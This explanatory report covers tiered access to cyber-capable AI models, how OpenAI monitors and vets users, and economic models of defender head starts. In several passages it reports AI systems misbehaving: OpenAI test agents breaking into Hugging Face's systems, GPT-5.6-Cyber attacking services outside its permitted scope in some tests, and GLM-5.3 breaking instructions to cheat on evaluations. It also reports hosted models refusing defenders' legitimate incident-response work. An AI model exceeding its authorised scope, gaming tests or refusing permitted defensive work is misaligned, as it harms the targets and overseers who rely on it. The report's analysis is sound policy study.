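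These checks are better at establishing identity than purpose. Documents can show that an applicant is a real person at a real company, but most of the information about what they intend to do comes from the applicant. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures will not prevent all misuse. The contract is meant to address some of the remaining risk by limiting customers to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. Customers break the agreement if they attack a live system without authorisation, give false information or fail to report that the information has changed.

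Approval covers particular credentials: the organisation's account number, its API keys (the codes its software uses to reach the model) and named users. The customer may not share these with outsiders or resell the abilities they unlock without OpenAI's written agreement, and it must report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This appears to apply even if the credentials were stolen. A large bank can probably bear that risk more easily than a two-person consultancy.

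Government users have their own version, Government Trusted Access for Cyber. They may use it only for defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government system or infrastructure the government has confirmed as protected. Contractors may use it for the same work but not for their general corporate security or for products they sell. OpenAI forbids offensive operations here too, so an agency may not use it to break into a foreign network.

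### What approval unlocks

System-level safeguards, which operate outside the model and screen requests, can stop an OpenAI model from helping with a cyber task. The model may also refuse because it was trained to. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards but leaves the refusal training in place.

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as combining exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with all safeguards on and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, so Blue makes almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* could not verify the figures.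 Because the requests are deliberately difficult, the results do not show how often Blue refuses the work that OpenAI recommends it for, such as analysing malware. OpenAI's August announcement gives no figure for that.

In August, the main benefit of Daybreak Red was that its model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refused fewer requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. It was not better at every task. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ExploitBench with the standard step limit and on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on the second test because it sometimes wrote shorter reports. These results contradict Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, which reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed OpenAI's other models on all tasks.

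That changed with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained further for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even counting only those Astra was willing to attempt. The top tier now restricts access to a model that is more capable as well as more willing. Astra itself remains heavily restricted. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) describes a test of attacks over a network in which Astra refused every task, even with Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent and failed only one, so the test probably contained about twenty tasks.

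Many defenders have complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that refusal rates were high across the leading models in August. In November, some researchers still objected that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

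OpenAI accepts that its filters block legitimate work and offers the Red tier to address this. It quotes the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company and early customer, who says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to complete in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI selected this testimonial, but the refusal figures also suggest a large change for Red users. Blue users have gained much less for advanced work, though they can apply again for the Red tier.

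### Monitoring and loss of access

OpenAI continues to monitor Daybreak accounts after approval. Since 1 September it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to gain access. It strongly recommends that users of Codex, its programming agent, turn on a mode in which a reviewer examines actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out. The reviewer can block an action that risks serious destruction. As of August, OpenAI had not made this mode compulsory.

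GPT-6 Cyber came with more controls. OpenAI looks for actions outside what the user has authorised and for signs of stolen credentials, and it blocks some high-risk assistance even for approved customers. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI also tested its safeguards with Dragos, an industrial security company, on a mock power plant. The test requests progressed from exploring the network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without permission. OpenAI then refined the safeguards.

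Customers have reason to worry about monitoring, because a security team's sessions with the model may describe unfixed flaws in the customer's products. OpenAI lets customers opt out of having their Daybreak usage used for training. Its August announcement lists monitoring as a condition of access but does not specify what OpenAI records or for how long it keeps that data.

Identity checks don't stop a model from going beyond its instructions while working for an honest customer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to the targets it is given. It tested this by placing a vulnerable service within the model's reach but outside the permitted scope. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93 per cent of tests (failing about once in 1,400), compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber (about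 once in 18). With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in every test. OpenAI designed the test with the July incident in mind, and results may differ when the model has other opportunities to exceed its scope.

OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access whenever it judges this necessary for safety, security or its own business. It decides alone and owes no refund, and the programme's terms include no appeal. This lets OpenAI act within minutes if it suspects an attack, but a hospital's security team could also lose its main tool during an emergency because of a false alarm, with no independent body to review the decision.

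| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Fable models; a weaker model answers when a filter fires | GPT-6 Astra, which refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Intermediate access | Cyber Verification Program: fewer refusals for approved defensive work | Daybreak Blue: general-purpose models without the system-level cyber filters |
| Strongest cyber access | Mythos models | Daybreak Red: specialised models, most recently GPT-6 Cyber |
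| Who gets the strongest access | Glasswing partners and other users Anthropic selects | Approved Red applicants; for GPT-6 Cyber, only selected Red customers at first |
| Government route | Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud | Government Trusted Access for Cyber, for defensive work only |

### Small defenders and the choice of who comes first

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only a small group, while OpenAI argued for wide distribution with safeguards that varied by user. The team that coined the term "differential access" argued in Lawfare that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into actual defence at the organisations that needed it most.

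Approving more accounts would only partly answer this criticism. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small organisations, local governments and volunteer maintainers may lack both the tools and the expertise and staff to use them. They also run abandoned packages and badly connected services that no large vendor is responsible for. Each defender has to fix the particular problems in its own systems, while an attacker can look for weak targets anywhere. Many of these organisations could therefore end up worse off even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI.

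OpenAI mainly tries to reach smaller organisations through intermediaries. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the companies that will use Daybreak's models to protect their own customers. This seems more realistic than expecting a small town to run GPT-6 Cyber itself, but it helps only those who already pay such a company or can afford to. For others, OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises usage credits, and both developers support repairs to widely used open-source software.

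Independent researchers often have the skill to use the strongest models but no large employer to vouch for them. OpenAI's programme is more open to them than Glasswing was, because individuals can apply for either Daybreak tier. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part. But it released GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable cyber model, first to selected Red customers and promised the others access later. This is closer to the selective approach OpenAI argued against in the spring.

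Some critics want the government to take over part of the job of choosing who gets access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call Glasswing and Trusted Access important but limited in scope, and want the US administration to lead efforts to expand them. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the administration should decide who gets full-strength cyber tools. Under this proposal, the administration would give verified access, with auditable logs, to qualified defenders in federal agencies, critical infrastructure and cleared contractors, and would admit new users quickly during a major incident.

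Public officials would at least have to answer for their choices in a way that Anthropic and OpenAI do not. A water company that both firms had turned down might have somewhere to complain. But most groups in the War on the Rocks proposal already have government connections, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program from home belongs to none of them. Officials would also need the companies' cooperation, because the companies run the models and see how customers use them.

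## What a head start for defenders is worth

Restricting a model can only delay attackers, so the value of doing so depends on how much defenders fix in the meantime. We can calculate that value first from the speed of patching alone, then add what attackers and developers might do.

### Patching speed

As a hypothetical example, suppose defenders publish a patch on the first day of their head start, and every 60 days half of the systems still exposed install it. The share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/60). If attackers catch up after 30 days, 71 per cent of systems are still exposed, compared with 25 per cent if they catch up after 120 days.

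| Time for half of exposed systems to install the patch | Still open after 30 days | Still open after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 25% | 0.4% |
| 60 days | 71% | 25% |
| 1 year | 94% | 80% |
| Never | 100% | 100% |

If half of owners install patches within 60 days, the extra 90 days protect another 46 per cent of systems. If it takes a year for half of them to do so, the same 90 days protect only about 15 per cent. A head start of any length is worthless where nobody installs patches, as on abandoned equipment.

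Defenders also use part of the head start to prepare the patch. If they need 45 days to find the flaw and test a repair, and then patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days, 42 per cent of systems are still vulnerable when a 120-day head start ends. A 30-day head start ends before the patch is ready, so all systems are still vulnerable.

### A race between one attacker and one defender

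*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of an AI model as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision first and the others respond. The players are a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab goes first and chooses a window, the number of rounds for which the defender has the new model while the attacker still has the previous one. A window of zero means public release. The lab can also choose an embargo, which withholds the new model from both. Each round stands for seven days, and the game lasts 48 rounds.

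In each round, the defender and the attacker can each take one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch ships, the attacker can instead find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Shipping a patch and using a finished exploit always succeed. The chance that any other step succeeds depends on the player's AI model, and a player who fails can try again in the next round.

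An attack does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of systems without the patch. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The lab's payoff is

U = u − c × L

where u is the defender's result (a negative number that counts the damage and the cost of the defender's own work), c is the cost of delaying release by one round, and L is the number of rounds for which the attacker goes without the new model. The lab works out how the other two would play under each possible window and picks the one with the highest U.

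Landolt and colleagues assumed that a flaw takes 63 days to fix, an industry average, and that one ninth of systems install the patch each week. They took the success rates from GPT-5.1, which they ran with different instructions to simulate five experts. Each simulated expert used benchmark results to estimate each AI model's chance of completing a step in a week. The estimated chance of building an exploit was 14 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26 per cent with Mythos Preview. The estimated chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24 to 31 per cent.

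A step with success rate k takes 1/k rounds on average, so adding up the steps shows who tends to finish first. For a single flaw that the attacker finds independently, and a window long enough to cover the race, the estimates give these averages:

| Lab's decision on Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
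| Defender first | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Embargo | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The defender has more steps to complete, so the attacker finishes first whenever both have the same AI model. Better models for both sides do not change this. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's total loss hardly changed (13.8 units against 13.2). Early access puts the defender slightly ahead, but luck still often decides who finishes first, and installing the fix takes another nine weeks. With two flaws in the game, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview cut attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

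Landolt and colleagues then varied the success rates within the range of the simulated experts' estimates, 150 times for each of four steps from one AI model to a newer one. Releasing the newer model to the defender first was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of these variations, depending on the step. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, it was best in 95 per cent, with a median window of 12 rounds, or 84 days. With two flaws instead of one, the best window was 24 rounds, or 168 days.

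### What the 95 per cent depends on

The draws vary only the success rates, not the rules of the game or the loss from delay, so they do not show a 95 per cent chance that early access is right in practice. The five simulated experts are also one language model in five roles, so their disagreement probably understates how uncertain the rates are.

The length of the window depends heavily on how much the lab loses from each week of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this and set the loss at 0.05 units a week, one twentieth of the damage from a week's attack on completely unpatched systems. At that rate, the lab loses 1.2 units over the 24-week window and the defender saves 3.48. If the lab lost more than about 0.145 units a week, a window that long would be worse than immediate public release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

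In the game, the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the lab ends the window, and no rival lab releases a comparable model before then. If a rival released one in week four, for example, the remaining weeks would still cost the first lab money but would give the defender no advantage.

The defender is also unusually competent. It can see how far the attacker has got, always makes the best available move and ships patches that work. Every system is patched within nine weeks of a patch's release, whereas nearly half would still be unpatched by then in the 60-day illustration. Landolt and colleagues argue that assuming such a strong defender makes their estimate of the benefit of early access more cautious, because the benefit comes from the difference between the two AI models. This is plausible for the assumption that the defender can see the attacker's progress, but less so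 for the assumption about installation, because shipping patches earlier achieves little if owners don't install them.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *The Oracle's Gambit*, gives reason to doubt that the patches would always work. On 209 publicly known flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 167 working attacks but only 120 successful repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex produced 161 attacks and 175 repairs, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried other attacks on software where the original attack no longer worked, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests. Some of those tests were on unfinished repairs, so the failure rate for finished patches may be lower.

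*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 attack-and-defence contests in which AI defenders patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws, while attacking agents got initial access in 28.3 per cent of cases. The defenders' advantage was no longer statistically significant once they also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion.

Real defenders also face many more flaws than the game's maximum of three. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation with limited capacity to repair flaws, and concludes that finding them faster does not by itself protect it. For a team already behind on repairs, early access to Mythos Preview might mostly add to the backlog.

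### Which actors a withheld model slows

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that the attacker has to wait for the lab. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper about open-weight models, drops that assumption and asks who could get a substitute elsewhere.

The lab chooses how to release the model, and three groups respond. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are a large, scattered population of maintainers and organisations. While the model is restricted, defenders and sophisticated attackers each decide how much effort to put into finding a substitute. More effort takes more resources but shortens the expected wait for one.

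The lab has four options: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by open weights, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey ranks them by their value to society, not by the lab's profit:

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [B(t) − H(t)] dt − I

B is the benefit of access at time t, and H is the harm. H grows more than proportionally as attackers' lead over defenders in capability increases. The factor e^(−rt) gives later years less weight. I is a one-time loss, which for open weights includes the loss from being unable to recall them.

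Each group waits a random time for a substitute, on average 1/λ years, where λ is the rate per year at which that group finds one. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the attackers' λ is higher. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for these attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

If a group finds substitutes for the model at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is equally useful to everyone, this is also how much an immediate release would add to the group's expected capability at that date. After one year the figure is 0.39 for sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for defenders, so release would help defenders more than these attackers. It is close to 1 for opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability,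 so restriction slows them most reliably.

Releasing a model can help attackers more than defenders if defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, or if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model no longer affects that state. Withholding it is then justified only if the other misuse and lasting losses this prevents outweigh the help defenders lose.

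### When the attackers' lag is uncertain

For early access to selected defenders, Commey calculates the chance that they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. In the opening illustration, half of the remaining systems install the patch every 60 days, so μ is about 4.2. With a guaranteed head start of 120 days, 75 per cent of systems are patched in time. If attackers can find a substitute before the 120 days are up, after a random wait that averages 1.05 years, the expected share falls to 67 per cent. If their average wait is three months, it falls to 48 per cent.

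A longer window cannot make up for slow deployment. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. With a one-year window, defenders succeed 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited window does not raise that figure.

Having several attackers shortens the head start further. If ten groups search independently and each would need 1.05 years on average, the first succeeds after about 38 days on average. Calculations that assume a single attacker therefore overstate how long defenders have before the first serious attack. Early access still has some value after the first group succeeds, because one group with the capability does less harm than ten.

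Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That fits theft and private purchases better than a rival's open-weight release, which would reach both groups on the same day. (The UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable closed ones in July 2026.)

To see which policy came out best overall, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

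| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Nobody has measured the inputs, so these shares are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, controlled access's share rose to 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. Controlled access did best where opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. The assumed benefits of open access affected the ranking at least as much as the attackers' speed did.

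None of the four policies matches Anthropic's release of Fable 5, which the public can use but not download. Anthropic can still monitor and withdraw it. Much of the permanent loss that counts against open weights in Commey's model would therefore not apply.

### What Hugging Face could use in July 2026

After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's response team had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, who draws on the published accounts, the team first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the models refused requests that contained the attackers' real commands and exploit code. Hugging Face thought the safeguards had mistaken the evidence for an attempted attack. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away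 from outside companies.

The attack came mainly from an internal OpenAI research model that was not available to the public, so restricting public access did not prevent it. The restrictions on commercial services also hindered the people responding. They managed to respond because they could use a capable published model that nobody could switch off or limit.

This is one incident, and Hugging Face did not name the services that refused or report how much time it lost. Nobody has tested whether a frontier model that accepted the requests would have done the job better. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, and said defenders should have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work the hosted ones refuse. A programme such as Daybreak might also help, if defenders get approval before an emergency begins.

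### Patches that reveal flaws

Giving some defenders early access to an AI model puts others at risk, because each patch those defenders publish shows attackers where to look for a flaw. Defenders can work on that flaw in secret only until the patch comes out, even if the model stays restricted for months.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a patch reveals. AI agents received 100 pairs of compiled programs, each pair containing a version with a real flaw and a patched version, but no source code or description. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 triggered the right flaw in 88 cases and built a working attack in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85 cases and built a working attack in 6. The open-weight Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 but built no working attacks. In a subset of 20 tasks, Codex succeeded in five when it had the patched program and in two when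 it did not. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only three tasks.

Most of these programs also lacked standard protections. When those protections were switched on, Codex could still break into only two of the 20 programs it had broken into before. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's abilities in vulnerability research, finds that the time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened, which counts against the claim in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the time from patch to exploit has fallen to hours. Individual exploits can still be that fast, as when Mythos Preview built one for a patched Linux flaw in under a day.

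A head start can still help after a patch appears. Landolt and colleagues use estimates in which an attacker with Opus 4.6 takes about six weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit. By then, roughly 65 per cent of systems in their game have installed the patch. With Mythos Preview, the attacker takes three and a half weeks, and only 38 per cent of systems have installed it by then. The argument from patches is therefore a better reason to help outsiders install them than to let attackers have the stronger model sooner.

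### Defenders left outside

In the opening illustration, every system is equally likely to get a patch. Suppose that organisations with early access are responsible for only 60 per cent of exposed systems, and that the rest find and repair nothing until the public release. A 120-day head start then leaves 55 per cent of all systems open instead of 25 per cent. Most of the open systems are in the excluded 40 per cent, whose owners had no say in the decision.

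Ee and colleagues use the term "offensive overhang" for the danger of denying a capability to all defenders. When a programme admits only some defenders, the rest face the same danger on a smaller scale.

Project Glasswing offers some evidence of what a head start is worth. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares thirteen firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix reported ones. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent.

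The share fell because the number of disclosures more than doubled while the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the fall does not show a drop in attacks. Mosk's results do suggest that the extra disclosures did not give attackers more to exploit, which is reassuring about the danger from published patches. However, Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes, and attackers generally lacked an equally strong model in the early months, so the protection has not been fully tested.

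The excluded firms fell behind in finding their own flaws, but independent researchers gave them some unexpected help. Researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They had no access to Mythos Preview and seem to have moved to code where they did not have to compete with it.

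Giving defenders early access for a limited period looks better than releasing a dangerous model immediately or withholding it from them altogether, provided the chosen defenders repair widely used software and attackers have no equivalent yet. The evidence for any particular length is weak. Commey suggests tying the window to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that could not otherwise deploy the patches. A developer would then have to show what defenders had done with the time. The window would also need a final end date, because if defenders keep missing the milestones, attackers may find a substitute while everyone else is still waiting for access.

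## How restrictions lose their effect

Attackers who cannot get a restricted model can look for something comparable elsewhere. Commey lists the routes open to them: developing a model themselves, theft, leaks, copying a model by training on its answers, buying access through a middleman, or waiting for a foreign or competing release. Each route delivers a substitute at some rate per year, and the attacker uses whichever arrives first. If the routes are independent, the rates add up:

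λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

The average wait is 1/λ, or 1.05 years at Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers. Suppose, using invented shares, that open-weight releases account for 0.60 of that rate, theft and leaks for 0.15, and everything else for 0.20. If the developer prevented all theft and leaks, the average wait would lengthen only to 1.25 years. Ending open-weight releases instead would lengthen it to 2.9 years. Whatever the true shares, closing a slow route adds little to the wait while a much faster one stays open.

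A substitute also has to suit the attacker's purpose. A model that matches Mythos Preview at finding flaws may still be unable to exploit them.

### Rival developers

On 30 April 2026, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Riegler and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The difference is too small to rank the models, especially since AISI had earlier reported a score of 73 per cent for Mythos Preview.

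GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 2 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 in May, when a later version of Mythos Preview managed 6. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

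AISI and Anthropic have both suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress. If so, any developer that keeps improving its models will eventually reach this level of skill, whether or not it wants to. Restricting a model can also create demand for a rival. Mistral AI, a French developer, began work on its own model after European banks failed to get access to Mythos.

A rival may restrict its model too, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the model helps attackers only if the rival's safeguards or customer checks are weaker than Anthropic's. Still, from the end of April, Anthropic could no longer decide alone who would have this capability.

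### Open-weight models

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is released, so it matters how soon such models match the restricted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

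The gap was larger on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimated from these results a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, models 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This conversion is rough, because AISI measured the lag and the doubling time on different sets of tasks. AISI also warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had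 made in April.

AISI also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. GLM-5.2 had scored 24 per cent, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, The Decoder reports. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, which the best closed models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

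Kimi K3 did better against a whole network. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. UK AISI / CAISI still concluded from that one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has network access. AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

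The gap on browser exploits may not matter much to many attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig said in July it had documented the first ransomware attack (locking a victim's data and demanding payment) that an AI agent carried out entirely on its own.

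Hardware remains a barrier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, though attackers could rent the machines. But Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion, about a ninth as many, and CAISI described it in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, and that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the restricted programmes. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the dangers of open weights. But they also admit that a competitor had largely caught up with Mythos Preview, which is poor advertising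 for Anthropic.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete multistage attacks. In separate evaluations, the model broke its instructions, so testers need to check how it reached its answers before they trust a high score.

The gap between open-weight and restricted models appears larger or smaller depending heavily on the test. The Russian-language report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, from the-geek.ru, describes two tests by the evaluation company Vals on simulated company networks. In one, the model entered through a public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach another. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81 per cent. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek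 and $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol. The gap would probably have been larger if the models had planned the attacks themselves instead of following multi-step instructions.

The strongest closed models still outperform the rest on harder tests. On 1 December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

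Nobody was watching for intruders on this network, testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a router set-up mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Even so, the failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models only a few months earlier, suggests that restricting access still keeps a valuable capability from attackers. If downloadable models also take 4 to 7 months to match GPT-6 Astra, an equivalent would appear between January and April 2027.

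### Better harnesses around weaker models

Attackers may not have to wait for a stronger model if they can get more out of a weak one. Fort's FreeBSD test is limited evidence for this, because the small models were shown the faulty function and didn't have to search a whole program for it, which is much harder.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a flaw. A model that always recognises the faulty function, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, produces about 500 false alarms along with the correct report. To search a whole program with such a model, an attacker needs a harness that narrows down where to look and discards the false alarms, as AISLE's scanner did.

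Riegler and colleagues tried to measure how much of such a result is due to the harness. They wrote a program of about 550 lines containing nine planted flaws and safe code designed to look suspicious. Several copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model searched it. The harness supplied pattern-matching rules for risky code, a hand-made collection of inputs likely to cause crashes, and a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

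When the team then removed the pattern matching and the hand-made inputs, the same model could not trigger any of the flaws. It flagged two of the faulty lines as suspicious and correctly identified the type of mistake in one of them. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient.

Their experiment is weak evidence that harnesses can replace strong models. Conventional tools did nearly all the work, and another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model. The team had also used the same nine flaws to improve the harness over five versions, and it did not test a larger model. It calls the experiment a case study and makes no claim about software in general. The experiment does show that a high score for a model and harness together may reveal very little about the model.

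Riegler and colleagues cite much better evidence from AgentFlow, another team's system that automatically redesigns the harness and keeps the changes that help. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, which a state agency or a well-funded criminal group could pay for but most individuals could not.

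A Security, an Israeli company, tested different models with the same harness. It generated new web applications, so no model could have seen them in training, and gave each one realistic defences and 14 planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run, and the other closed models did worse.

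Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 to find with DeepSeek and $31.85 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although these figures leave out parts of a full scan. A Security did not test any of Anthropic's models, and planted web flaws are probably much easier to find than zero-days in a browser. But for that easier work, an attacker with a good harness seems to gain little from a restricted model.

Defenders of restrictions reply that restrictions still gain time. Riegler and colleagues accept this, but think most of the time gained applies to particular attacks on particular products. They argue that the general ability has already spread, citing GPT-5.5 and AgentFlow. They also consider the objection that good harnesses require expertise the typical attacker lacks. They answer that policy is aimed at states and organised criminals, who have that expertise, and that others can copy a harness once someone publishes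 it.

Restrictions protect against less skilled attackers more than this answer suggests. In Commey's model, restrictions delay this group more reliably than any other. Better harnesses also help the strongest models, so they can make everyone more capable without closing the gap between open and restricted models. A developer can only measure what its own harness gets out of a model, so someone else may later get more. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that this is the best argument for restricting access.

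### Unauthorised access

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg News reported that several people in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview without permission. They reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models.

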